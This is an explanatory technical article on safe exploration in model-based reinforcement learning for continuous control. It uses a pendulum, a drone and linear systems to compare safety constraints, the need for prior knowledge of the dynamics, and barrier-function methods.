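# Safe exploration with continuous states and actions: what model-based reinforcement learning can and cannot guarantee

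## Learning to control an unknown system without accidents

Safe exploration is the problem of learning to control a system by trying things out on it without causing an accident. It is part of reinforcement learning, in which a program (the learner, or agent) improves its behaviour from the results of its own actions. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning came in video games and Go, where a failed attempt does no damage, but a drone that fails an attempt may not fly again. Most learning algorithms aim for a good controller in the end and put no limits on what happens before then, whereas safe exploration adds those limits. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), Wendl, As and colleagues accept poor performance during learning but require safety in every episode, or trial run.

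### A pendulum with a weak motor

Take a rod with a weight at its upper end and a motor at its pivot. The task is to keep the rod upright. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues used this machine, in simulation, as the test case of *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). It obeys the equation

m l² ψ″ = m g l sin ψ − λ ψ′ + u

where ψ is the angle from upright, ψ′ and ψ″ are the angular velocity and acceleration, m is the mass, l the length, g the strength of gravity, λ the friction and u the torque from the motor. The pull of gravity grows as the rod leans, while the torque has a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is half of m g l. At a lean of 30 degrees sin ψ equals one half, and the motor at full power only just balances gravity. From any rest position beyond that, the rod falls whatever the motor does. If the rod is already swinging outward, the point of no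 return comes earlier. So a state can be doomed some time before anything has visibly gone wrong.

The *state* x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, here the angle and the angular velocity. The *action* u is what the controller chooses, here the torque. A digital controller acts at fixed intervals, perhaps fifty times a second, and the motion from one instant to the next follows the rule

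x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t).

The function f is the *dynamics*, and w(t) is *noise*, a small random disturbance such as a draught or play in the gears. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. The *reward* is a number that scores each step and is high when the rod is near upright. The learner looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward. If f is known, finding that policy is an optimal control problem, and a computer can work on it without running the machine. In reinforcement learning, f is unknown at the start.

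### Why a learner has to take risks

A learner that always picks the action that looks best on present evidence will never find out whether a neglected action is better, so it has to explore. Common methods pick an action at random now and then, or treat untried actions as if they were excellent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that these methods make no attempt to avoid danger. It adds that more sophisticated exploration could do more harm than random choice by pursuing a bad plan coherently. With the pendulum, for example, random torques largely cancel out, whereas full power to the left for one second topples the rod.

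Random exploration works because it eventually tries everything, but Berkenkamp's dissertation, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), observes that this also makes a safety violation likely at some point. The dissertation contrasts random exploration with a flying robot that learns cautiously. The robot first hovers. Once it has data on hovering, it flies slowly enough to stop before any obstacle, and it speeds up only as it learns more.

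Yang, Zheng and Li note in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) that a learner trained on a high-fidelity simulator or a massive set of recorded data does not need safe exploration, but that perfect simulators are rare in robotics and driving. A policy trained in an imperfect simulator still has to avoid accidents if it continues to learn on the real machine, though it starts from a better point.

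### Learning with a model and without one

*Model-free* methods adjust the policy directly from recorded runs. The classic algorithm REINFORCE, for example, weights the actions in each run by the run's total reward. Such methods do not predict where an untried action would lead. *Model-based* reinforcement learning uses the same records to estimate f. Each step on the machine supplies one example, consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The learner chooses its policy by planning or training inside the estimated model, where it can topple the pendulum repeatedly without damaging the machine.

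This is the main reason work on safe exploration tends to rely on models of the system's dynamics, though not all of it does. Berkenkamp also tuned the controller of a real quadrotor safely without learning its dynamics, by modelling how performance and safety vary with the controller's settings. Wendl and colleagues describe such methods as limited to a few parameters.

A learned model is useful for safety only if it comes with a reliable estimate of its errors, which have two causes. Noise (*aleatoric* uncertainty) makes two runs from the same state under the same policy come out differently, and no amount of data removes it. Ignorance of the dynamics f (*epistemic* uncertainty) shrinks with more data. An example of ignorance is the learner's initial model in the 2017 pendulum experiment, which had too low a mass and no friction. A cautious controller has to leave a margin for both noise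 and ignorance, but only the margin for ignorance gets smaller as it learns.

Planning with the single best estimate of f ignores this margin, and it fails even in tiny problems. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives an example with two equally likely worlds and a policy that is unsafe under that belief but safe in the average of the two. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in controllers trained to swing up a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart. The learner violated the safety constraint in both tasks when it was imposed only on the model's average prediction, but satisfied it throughout training when it was imposed on every one of a set of sampled models.

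### What continuity changes

A maze has finitely many positions, and a learner can return to each of them until it knows what happens there. The pendulum's angle and speed vary continuously, so it will practically never be in exactly the same state twice. The learner therefore has to use what it knows about neighbouring states to infer whether a new one is safe.

The usual licence for the inference is *Lipschitz continuity*, a cap L on how fast a quantity can change with distance. Let g(s) measure how safe state s is, and let h be the lowest acceptable value. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) the learner may add a new state s to its safe set if some other state s′ satisfies

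l(s′) − L · ‖s − s′‖ ≥ h

where l(s′) is a cautious lower estimate of g(s′), and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two states. With h = 0, L = 2 and a lower estimate of 0.3, everything within a distance of 0.15 counts as safe. An older approach did without L. The learner in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) keeps a memory of past cases and treats a state as unknown if it lies farther than a fixed distance from all of them. That is sensible, but a fixed distance by itself proves nothing, since a system may change a great deal within it. In a discontinuous system, as Berkenkamp and colleagues remark, even a slight change of policy can produce drastically different behaviour.

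Testing every cell of a fine grid does not remove the need for inference, and it quickly becomes impractical as dimensions are added. With 100 points along each dimension, a pendulum with two state variables and one action has a million cells. At fifty tests a second, covering them would take under six hours, if someone could place the rod in each starting position by hand. A drone's state alone has twelve variables, which describe its position, orientation, and the corresponding velocities, so its grid has 100¹², or 10²⁴, cells. A computer checking a billion cells every second would need about 32 million years, and testing them all in flight would be impossible. The grid may still be too coarse, and halving its spacing in twelve dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 4,096. Even then, drawing conclusions about the gaps between points requires an assumption such as Lipschitz continuity.

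### Identification, and the puzzle it poses

*System identification* means estimating a system's dynamics from data. It is full when the estimate's error is small everywhere that matters. Control engineers usually identify the system first and then design the controller. Berkenkamp names two drawbacks of this order. The system performs poorly during identification, and the engineer has to learn about the whole environment, including regions the task never enters.

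How hard identification is depends on what the engineer already knows. Dividing the pendulum equation by m l² gives ψ″ = a sin ψ − b ψ′ + c u, where a, b and c are unknown. Small wobbles around the upright position are enough to estimate all three, and the equation then predicts the motion at 90 degrees, even though nobody has tested it there. But suppose a loose cable, unknown to the engineer, pulls on the rod beyond 20 degrees. Wobbles of five degrees carry no information about the cable. Only an experiment beyond 20 degrees would, and its outcome is uncertain.

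Identifying an unknown system takes experiments, which are safe only if something about the system is already known. According to Yang and colleagues, the learner may collect data only inside the zone it can certify as safe, but it can enlarge that zone only if its model improves outside it. They consider safe exploration almost impossible without any model. Practical work so far is consistent with this. Before Vignola and colleagues used their method on a remote-controlled race car, they calibrated its model on recorded drives of the real car.

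A learner that starts with a small certified zone can expand it. It collects data inside the zone to improve its model, uses the improved model to certify a somewhat larger zone, and repeats the process. Yang and colleagues show that this process can stop while the model is still uncertain outside the zone, leaving a final zone smaller than the true dynamics would allow. Any useful safety guarantee therefore has to hold while part of the system is unknown, perhaps permanently. The central question of the field is how much can be guaranteed under those conditions.

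### Origins

Researchers first worked the problem out for systems with finitely many states. Moldovan and Abbeel noticed that most exploration algorithms with proven performance assume *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other and so can recover from any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter that crashes or a skier who descends into a valley without a lift. Moldovan and Abbeel called a policy safe if the system can return home with at least a chosen probability whenever the operator ends the experiment. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case, so they enforced a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Amodei and colleagues then gave safe exploration a section in their 2016 list of AI safety problems and called it arguably the most studied of them. They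 argued that a general theory was needed because hard-coded safeguards, such as a rule that makes a helicopter climb when it is too near the ground, work only while the designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause had a rover explore an unknown map outwards from points known to be safe. The theory has never covered every cause of accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses two accidents with self-driving vehicles in which US investigators blamed inadequate safety measures around the system more than the technical failure.

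### The form of a guarantee

Theorems on safe exploration differ a great deal in their mathematics but nearly all share one shape:

*If the premises hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system satisfies the constraint throughout the time span.*

δ is the risk of failure that the designer accepts, say 0.01. A model is *calibrated* if its error bounds contain the true dynamics everywhere at once, with the chosen probability. The *plausible dynamics* are all those that agree with the prior assumptions and the data so far. Three results from 2026 fill in the blanks as follows.

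| Work | Premises | Probability | Constraint | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* | Valid error bounds; a safe starting set; safety measure g with Lipschitz constant L | 1 − δ | g at least h in each state visited | All steps |
| Wendl and colleagues | Gaussian noise; Lipschitz dynamics of limited complexity; a calibrated model; a policy already known to be safe | 1 − δ | Expected discounted cost at most d | Every episode |
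| Vignola and colleagues | Gaussian noise; a prior model with a known limit on its error; a policy that is safe, with room to spare, under all initially plausible dynamics | 1 − 2δ | Expected total cost at most d | Every episode, and the final policy |

The guarantee in the first row can be proved as follows. Assume that the error bounds are correct at every state and every step, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. The starting states are safe by premise. Suppose that all states certified so far are safe, and consider a newly certified state s. The rule certified s because the lower estimate at some state s′ exceeds h by at least L times the distance between s′ and s. The true value at s′ is at least this estimate, and the true value at s is lower by at most L times the distance. The value at s is therefore at least h, so s is safe. Since the learner moves only among certified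 states, it has no accidents with probability at least 1 − δ.

The system can fail only if the error bounds are wrong somewhere, which makes the guarantee much stronger than one that covers each step separately. A controller that has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each step has about a 63 per cent chance of failing within a thousand steps. Under a joint guarantee with δ = 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 1 per cent however long the system runs.

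The theorem's probability bound does not cover the chance that its premises are false. If the true L is 3 and the engineer assumed 2, the theorem does not apply, even with a smaller δ. The constraints in the table also differ in strength. The first forbids every unsafe state, while a limit on expected cost can hold even if an individual run ends in a crash.

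## What it means for a learner to be safe

Most safety theorems use one of five kinds of constraint. In the table, x(t) is the state at step t, and a run lasts T steps. X is the *permitted region*, the set of states that are acceptable in themselves, such as every position on the near side of a wall.

| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | The expected total cost of a run is at most a budget d |
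| Joint probability | P(x(t) ∈ X for every t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ |
| Certainty | P(x(t) ∈ X for every t from 0 to T) = 1 |
| Stability | A run that starts in a region R never leaves R, and x(t) approaches a target state |
| Returnability | Whenever the operator stops the run, a return policy brings the system home with at least a chosen probability |

A policy can meet one of these conditions and badly fail another.

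### Budgets on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds two things to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem: a cost c(x, u) ≥ 0 for taking action u in state x, and a budget d. The learner's task is to

maximise E[Σ r(x(t), u(t))] subject to E[Σ c(x(t), u(t))] ≤ d,

where r is the reward, the sums run over the steps of an episode, and E is the average over noise and starting states. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, give the example of a robot that earns more reward the closer it is to its destination and pays a cost of 1 for each collision.

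The budget limits only the average cost per episode. Suppose a policy crashes a drone in 1 per cent of episodes, a crash has a cost of 50, and nothing else has a cost. The expected cost is 0.5, so the policy meets a budget of 1. But over 500 independent episodes, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) object in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* that violations under such a budget can be arbitrarily large and frequent, because the budget ignores how widely the cost varies around its mean. This slightly overstates the problem. Violations cannot be both arbitrarily large and arbitrarily frequent, because by Markov's inequality the chance that the total cost reaches k is at most d/k.

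Damage can still vary widely between episodes when only its average is limited. In a toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, until a move to the right ends both. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, the optimal policy moves left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its damage averages exactly 5, but one episode in six has none and about 16 per cent have ten units or more. If damage must stay within 5 in every episode, the optimal policy moves left five times and then right. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, so the stricter constraint does not reduce the average reward here, but the policy must keep track of the damage already done. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, a cap on the total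 can be turned into a rule that the damage at each step must not exceed what remains of the cap.

Some CMDPs, including Wendl and colleagues', also discount the cost, so a cost at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a single cost of 50 at step 500 adds only 0.33 to the total. A policy that is certain to crash at step 500 therefore meets a budget of 1, unless the designer lets the cost continue after the crash.

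### Staying in the permitted region

If each crash has a cost of 50 and ends the episode, an expected-cost budget of 1 is equivalent to a crash probability of at most 2 per cent. Limits on expected cost and joint probability are no longer equivalent when a run can spend several steps outside X. But if each such step has a cost of 1, Wachi and colleagues prove that a budget of δ guarantees the joint constraint with the same δ, because the probability of at least one violation is never more than the expected number of violations.

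The reverse does not hold. A robot that slips off its path in 1 per cent of runs and needs 100 steps to climb back satisfies the joint constraint with δ = 0.01, but its expected cost is 1. To meet a budget of 0.01, it could slip only once in 10,000 runs. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find that a constraint on a suitable cost can imply the probability constraint without being equivalent to it.

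Much work in control uses a weaker condition, which limits the risk at each step separately:

P(x(t) ∈ X) ≥ 1 − δ for every t.

Koller and colleagues contrast this per-step definition with their own joint definition. A learner can meet the per-step definition and still violate the constraint in every run. Suppose a patrol robot crosses a forbidden strip exactly once per run, at a step drawn at random from 100. At any given step it is outside the strip with probability 99 per cent, so it passes the per-step test with δ = 0.01, yet every run contains a violation. It also passes if the designer averages the probability over the steps, which is why *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) treats such an average as a necessary condition for safety but not a sufficient one. That paper tightens the requirement on the average enough to cover a chosen number of steps.

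Joint constraints are hard to optimise because "every state was permitted" is not a sum over steps, so most researchers approximate them. Mestres and colleagues handle them directly by scoring each run as a success or a failure and estimating the failure rate from many runs. To keep the sampling error below one percentage point with 99 per cent probability, their bound requires more than 100,000 runs before each policy change. They trained their humanoid robot and drone controllers in simulation and then transferred them to the machines.

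### Why certainty is out of reach

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a system with a single position x, whose next position is

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t).

If a and b are known exactly, a controller can set the expected next position, a x(t) + b u(t), but it cannot control the noise w(t). Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, the next position has a positive probability of falling outside any finite limits whatever the controller does, so no policy can guarantee that the position stays within them.

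How much this matters depends on the limits. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 and the controller aims for 0 at every step. With limits at ±3, the position crosses them about once in 370 steps, or about every seven seconds at fifty steps a second. With limits at ±10, the average wait is about 40 trillion years. Over an infinite run, though, the system leaves any bounded region with probability 1, as *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out. Both that paper and *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) therefore bound the probability of leaving within a fixed number of steps K.

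Schiffer and Janson move the constraint from the actual position to the expected one:

D_L ≤ a x(t) + b u(t) ≤ D_U.

This condition does not include the noise from the coming step, so a controller that knows a and b can satisfy it with certainty. If the limits D_L and D_U are far enough inside the real ones, the actual position is also safe with high probability. For example, if the real limits are ±10 and the total risk allowed over 1,000 steps is 1 per cent, each step can have a risk of 0.001 per cent, and the expected position has to stay within about ±5.6. For a million steps, that range shrinks only to about ±4.3. If the noise has a known maximum, setting D_L and D_U inside the real limits by that amount makes the actual position certain to be safe.

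When a and b are unknown, the learner can still break the rule by estimating them wrongly. Schiffer and Janson therefore allow their algorithm to break it at least once in a run of T steps, but only with a probability that shrinks faster than 1/T as T grows.

A guarantee can treat ignorance and noise separately, so the meaning of δ depends on which of them it covers. The definition of Koller and colleagues has no time limit, which is possible because their system has no process noise. Their δ covers only the chance that the model's error bounds are wrong. The theorem of As and colleagues allows for Gaussian noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within budget in every episode, and that expectation is an average over the noise. For the drone with a crash cost of 50 and a budget of 1, this allows a crash probability of up to 2 per cent in each episode even if the model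 is right, so δ = 0.01 would not mean a 1 per cent risk of crashing.

### Permitted states that are already lost

A system can be in the permitted region and still have no way to avoid leaving it, as when the pendulum leans too far for its motor to bring it back. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour.

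The boundary is easy to calculate. A vehicle with speed v and maximum deceleration ū needs a distance of v²/(2ū) to stop. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) works through this case for a robot. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour (44.7 metres per second) with brakes that deliver 8 metres per second squared needs 125 metres to stop. If the car is 100 metres from the wall and the driver brakes at once, it still hits the wall at about 20 metres per second.

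A safe set excludes such states. It is a subset of X that is *control invariant*, meaning that some controller can keep the system inside it forever. For the car, the largest such set contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves room to stop. The designer can usually write down X in advance, but the safe set depends on the dynamics, which the learner has yet to learn. Suppose the road may be icy and ū could be anything from 4 to 8. Then only distances of at least 250 metres are safe under all plausible dynamics. Between 125 and 250 metres the car may well be safe, but the learner cannot certify it.

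### Stability and the way back

Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety as stability. A *region of attraction* is a set of states from which a given policy brings the system to a target state without leaving the set. For a self-driving car, the target might be driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane. The learner must not take an exploratory action that moves the system out of the region, or adopt a policy that shrinks it. Proofs that a set is a region of attraction usually use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step.

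Stability concerns convergence, whereas the other constraints on states concern limits, a distinction that *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) also draws. A system can satisfy either without the other. Suppose there is a wall at −0.5. Under a policy that gives x(t+1) = −0.9 x(t), every starting point converges to 0, but a run that starts at 1 moves next to −0.9, beyond the wall. If instead x(t+1) = −x(t), a run that starts at 0.3 never reaches the wall but never settles either. A stability guarantee therefore protects against the wall only if the region of attraction lies inside X. Convergence to a single state also requires that there be no persistent noise, and the 2017 theorem assumes a system without any.

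Returnability instead protects the learner's ability to keep exploring. A rover at the bottom of a crater may break no limit, but it cannot explore further if it cannot climb out. Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return policy that works well enough across all the worlds the learner considers possible. At a fork where one road leads home and the other over a cliff, a robot that does not know which is which cannot rely on finding the way back, even though one exists in either world. Going to the fork is therefore unsafe.

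They also show that a list of safe states cannot replace the definition, because safety may depend on how often a policy visits a state. Crossing a bridge that has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each time may be acceptable once but not every day. This objection applies to systems with random transitions. Without noise, a control-invariant set remains safe however often the system visits each part of it.

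Their condition requires only that the robot can get home, so a robot that drives through a flower bed on the way still satisfies it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* also requires the route home to pass only through safe states. Its algorithm starts with the safe states that can reach home in one step, then repeatedly adds safe states that can reach the set in one step, until the set stops growing. When transitions are random, a planned route is not enough, because the next step may leave it. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) therefore keeps only states from which every possible outcome of the next step still leaves a way back.

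### During learning or only afterwards

Safe exploration requires every policy the learner tries to satisfy the chosen constraint. For an expected-cost budget d, this means J(π_n) ≤ d for every n, where J(π_n) is the expected cost of the policy used in episode n. A learner that crashes 300 drones before it learns to fly well has not explored safely, even though its final policy meets the budget.

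For a long time, algorithms for such budgets usually aimed to be safe only at the end of training. Among those listed in the 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues that learn by trial and error under such a budget, almost none has a safety guarantee during training, and many have no proven guarantee at all. Wendl, Vignola, As and their colleagues have since proved safety results that hold in every episode.

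A guarantee for each policy separately is again weaker than one for all of them together. Mestres and colleagues' method changes its policy many times, and their bound on the total risk grows in proportion to the number of changes. To keep that total at 1 per cent over 1,000 changes, the risk for each change must be at most 0.001 per cent. The number of runs needed depends on the logarithm of the risk, so this stricter limit at most roughly doubles the data for each change.

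Experimenters often report the average cost over all of training instead. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) argues that such averages don't capture how severe a long spell of unsafe behaviour is. A motor that overheats a hundred times for one second each has the same average as one that overheats for a hundred seconds straight and burns out. The paper proposes a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps.

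### Choosing a definition

Expected-cost budgets are popular partly because costs add up over time just as rewards do, so methods for maximising reward carry over with little change. They are also general, since the designer can attach a cost to almost anything, and a suitable cost can enforce a limit on the probability of failure. Wendl and colleagues add that a separate budget stops the learner from accepting more harm in exchange for more reward, which a single score combining the two would allow.

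These are good reasons to use a budget for harms that are tolerable individually but matter in total, such as wear, wasted energy or light scrapes. If a single accident is unacceptable, the designer has to set the budget small enough to keep the probability of an accident as low as they want, and the resulting policy may be more cautious than necessary. A joint probability constraint lets the designer limit that probability directly, which suits a drone flying near people, but it makes the optimisation problem harder.

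It makes sense to require certainty when disturbances have a known maximum, or when the limit applies to something the controller sets directly, such as motor torque. Stability suits tasks that hold a system near one operating point, like hovering or balancing, but it suits a delivery drone less well because the drone is meant to keep moving. Returnability matters most when nobody can retrieve the machine.

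## Why some knowledge of the system is needed in advance

Suppose a learner knows the permitted region X but nothing at all about the dynamics f. It is in a permitted state x and has to choose its first action. The argument that it cannot choose one safely rests on three premises:

1. Some states lie outside X.
2. The learner cannot rule out any dynamics. So for each action u, some plausible dynamics take the system from x to a state outside X.
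3. An action counts as safe only if it keeps the system in X under all plausible dynamics.

It follows that no action counts as safe, not even waiting, since its result is also unknown. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument about starting points. Wherever the experimenter releases the system, some imaginable dynamics would quickly take it out of the safe region.

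Premise 2 fails at x = 0 if the learner knows that the system is linear. With x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), the action u = 0 at x = 0 gives an expected next position of 0 for every a and b. Schiffer and Janson's system starts at 0, so u = 0 satisfies their constraint on the first step, although they write that without prior knowledge no first action is sure to be safe for all a and b. Their claim becomes true one step later, when noise has moved the system away from 0. Without noise, the system could stay at 0 forever, but the learner would learn nothing about a or b because both would be multiplied by zero.

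A designer could relax premise 3 by assigning a probability to each plausible model of the dynamics and accepting actions that are unlikely to cause harm, but those probabilities would themselves be prior knowledge.

The same difficulty arises for rewards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. The paper identifies three ways to address this problem in the literature: assume that the learner can recover from every error, give it prior knowledge, or let it ask for help.

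Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that, without advance knowledge of their environment, are guaranteed to approach optimal performance in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out an environment in advance. They prove that if no course of action earns near-maximal reward for ever, then with probability 1 any event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

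### Why measurements alone do not help

Suppose the learner has somehow made a thousand safe measurements. If f may be discontinuous, then for any state and action the learner has not tried, some function agrees with all the measurements and still sends the system out of X. Practically every state in a continuous space is new, so the learner is no better off than at the start.

This argument fails if the learner knows a Lipschitz constant L, because each measurement then also limits the function's values at nearby points. But if the learner knows only that some L exists, it can conclude nothing about points it hasn't measured, because a steep enough function can pass through all the measurements and still leave X at the next point.

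To choose its first measurement, even a learner that knows L needs at least one state and action, or one policy, that it already knows to be safe. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) compares its own assumption of this kind to the "safe initial seed" in other work on safe exploration. It also compares it to an assumption in model predictive control, where a controller replans at every step and researchers assume a safe set in which each plan can end.

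### How much knowledge is enough

The linear system above shows how much difference prior knowledge makes. Suppose the permitted interval is −1 to 1, the noise satisfies |w| ≤ 0.1, and a lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The number b is the actuator's strength.

If b lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the policy u = −0.8x is safe for ever. It gives

x(t+1) = (a − 0.8b) x(t) + w(t),

and the factor a − 0.8b lies between −0.4 and 0.8. From any permitted state, the next state is therefore at most 0.9 from zero. But this policy never reveals a and b, because the data depend only on a − 0.8b. The pairs a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and a = 1.2, b = 1 both give a factor of 0.4, so they produce identical runs under the same noise. To tell them apart, the learner has to depart from the policy. The remaining margin of 0.1 lets it add a push of up to 0.067 in either direction. Schiffer and Janson require their starting controller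 to leave a small margin for the same purpose.

Now let b lie anywhere between 0.1 and 3. At x = 1, no action is safe for all of these values. If the actuator is weak (b = 0.1), a = 1.2 and w = 0.1, the next state is 1.3 + 0.1u, so u must be −3 or lower. If the actuator is strong (b = 3), a = 0.8 and w = −0.1, the next state is 0.7 + 3u, so u must be at least −0.57.

At x = 0, however, the learner can safely apply u = 0.25. The next state is 0.25b + w, which lies between −0.075 and 0.85. If the learner observes 0.25, b must lie between 0.6 and 1.4, because the noise is at most 0.1. The policy u = −0.8x then gives a factor between −0.32 and 0.72, which keeps the state within 0.82 of zero. This one measurement is enough to certify the policy for the whole interval, even though the upper bound on b is still more than twice the lower bound.

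In general, a safe action exists at x = 1 exactly when the upper limit on b is at most 17/3, or about 5.7, times the lower limit. A single linear policy is then safe everywhere in the interval. In the first case, the upper limit was 3 times the lower limit. In the second, it was 30 times the lower limit before the measurement and 2.3 times after.

If the learner instead observes 0.125, b could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, a ratio of 9, and a second experiment is needed. From x = 0.125 the learner can safely apply u = 0.8, which leads to a state between 0.08 and 0.97. The result narrows b to a range at most 0.31 wide, which is always enough for a safe policy. The learner could not have stayed safe by putting off its experiments, because with u = 0, a = 1.2 and w = 0.1 at every step, the state passes 1 on the seventh step.

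Finally, suppose a and b could be any numbers. Then no action is safe at x = 0.9. For any u, the true values could be b = 1 and a = (2 − u)/0.9, which would make the next state 2 + w, well outside the interval.

Ahmadi and colleagues formalise this process for systems without a control input. They call a state safe if a system that starts there stays in the safe region under all plausible dynamics. A new measurement can rule out some of these dynamics but never add any, so the set of safe states never shrinks.

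Schiffer and Janson give a condition that guarantees a safe starting controller exists for their scalar system when the noise is bounded. It limits the width of the ranges for a and b. With the numbers from the first case, it allows a width of only about 0.26 in long runs, but the policy above was safe with a range of width 1 for b, so the condition is much stricter than necessary. They say that, to their knowledge, nobody has determined exactly how much prior information is needed.

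### Recovering the drift from a short history

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, show that a controller can do without any prior model of a system's uncontrolled motion if it knows enough about the actuators. Their system runs in continuous time:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x) u.

Here ẋ is the velocity of the state, f is the *drift* (how the state moves without control), and g describes the effect of the actuators. A known *barrier function* φ is positive inside the permitted region and zero on its boundary. Its gradient ∇φ points in the direction of φ's fastest increase.

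One instantaneous sample is provably not enough to guarantee safety, even if the controller knows g exactly. Suppose the system is on the boundary of the safe set and the controller has observed only the current state. Whatever action u it chooses, the drift there might be f(x) = −∇φ(x) − g(x)u. The velocity would then be −∇φ(x), φ would fall at the rate ‖∇φ(x)‖², and the system would leave the safe set at once.

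A record of the last moments, however short, is enough under their assumptions. The algorithm works as follows:

1. While φ(x) is above a small threshold θ, an ordinary controller chooses the actions.
2. When φ(x) falls to θ, the algorithm computes the velocity v just before that moment. This velocity equals f(x) + g(x)u_last, where u_last is the last action, so it includes the unknown drift.
3. The algorithm computes ∇φ·v, the rate at which φ was changing, and compares it with a chosen recovery rate η > 0.
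4. It then changes the action so as to change the velocity by −α∇φ, where α = (∇φ·v − η)/‖∇φ‖². As a result, φ rises at the rate η. If the engineer knows the actuators' strength only within limits, the algorithm picks a correction that achieves at least η for every strength within them.

This works because the drift is continuous and the state cannot jump, so the drift is the same just before and just after the action changes. Since φ rises whenever it is at or below θ, the system cannot cross the boundary.

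One test uses the system ẋ = 1.5x + u, with the state limited to ±0.2. The ordinary controller, u = −x, is too weak and lets the state grow. At the starting state of 0.1999, the velocity is about 0.1 and the last action about −0.2, so the drift must be about 0.3. The algorithm subtracts four times the velocity from the action, making it −0.6, and the state moves back inwards at a speed of 0.3. Five other adaptive methods in the comparison needed more data before they behaved safely.

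The theorem depends on several premises that real machines may not meet.

The controller must know which way each actuator pushes. In the test, a velocity of 0.1 under an action of −0.2 could mean a drift of 0.3 with a normal actuator or a drift of −0.1 with a reversed one. If the actuator were reversed, the correction to −0.6 would drive the state outwards at a speed of 0.5. Ray and colleagues argue that the direction is often clear from the mechanics. For example, a bicycle steered left turns left.

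The proof requires an actuator for every state dimension, so that the state can be pushed in any direction. A pendulum's motor changes the angular velocity at once but the angle only later, so it cannot immediately correct an angle that exceeds its limit. The same is true of position limits on most machines driven by forces. The paper's own bicycle example, meant to illustrate the assumptions, does not satisfy this one because it has two state variables and only one input, steering. The simulated vehicle also had one input, with four state variables, and it stayed safe throughout training, but its barrier function involved only the two variables that steering affects directly.

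The theorem doesn't limit the size of the action. With unlimited force in every direction, the controller can prevent a violation from any permitted state, so it can wait until the system is almost at the boundary. With a limited actuator, it has to react earlier. Ray and colleagues suggest raising θ in that case, but choosing an adequate θ requires a bound on the drift, which is the kind of knowledge the theorem was meant not to require.

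Ray and colleagues assume continuous time and exact measurement, and leave discrete time and noise to future work. If a position sensor has an error of up to 1 millimetre, a velocity calculated from two readings 1 millisecond apart can be wrong by 2 metres per second. A shorter interval makes the possible error larger.

Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* surveys results that show how much discrete time matters. One concerns the system ẋ = f(x) + u, where the drift f is unknown but has size at most L|x| + c, and the controller can change its action u only every h seconds. If Lh exceeds 7.53, for every controller some drift sends the state to infinity. If Lh is below log 4 (about 1.39), a controller can keep the state bounded whatever the drift. At fifty actions a second, a controller can guarantee a bounded state if L is below 69, and none can if L is above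 377.

When the system itself moves in discrete steps, x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t), one controller keeps the state bounded for every f whose slope, ignoring bounded irregularities, is less than 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. It estimates f from the nearest state it has visited and steers the state toward the middle of the range visited so far. If the slope can equal or exceed that value, every controller fails for some f.

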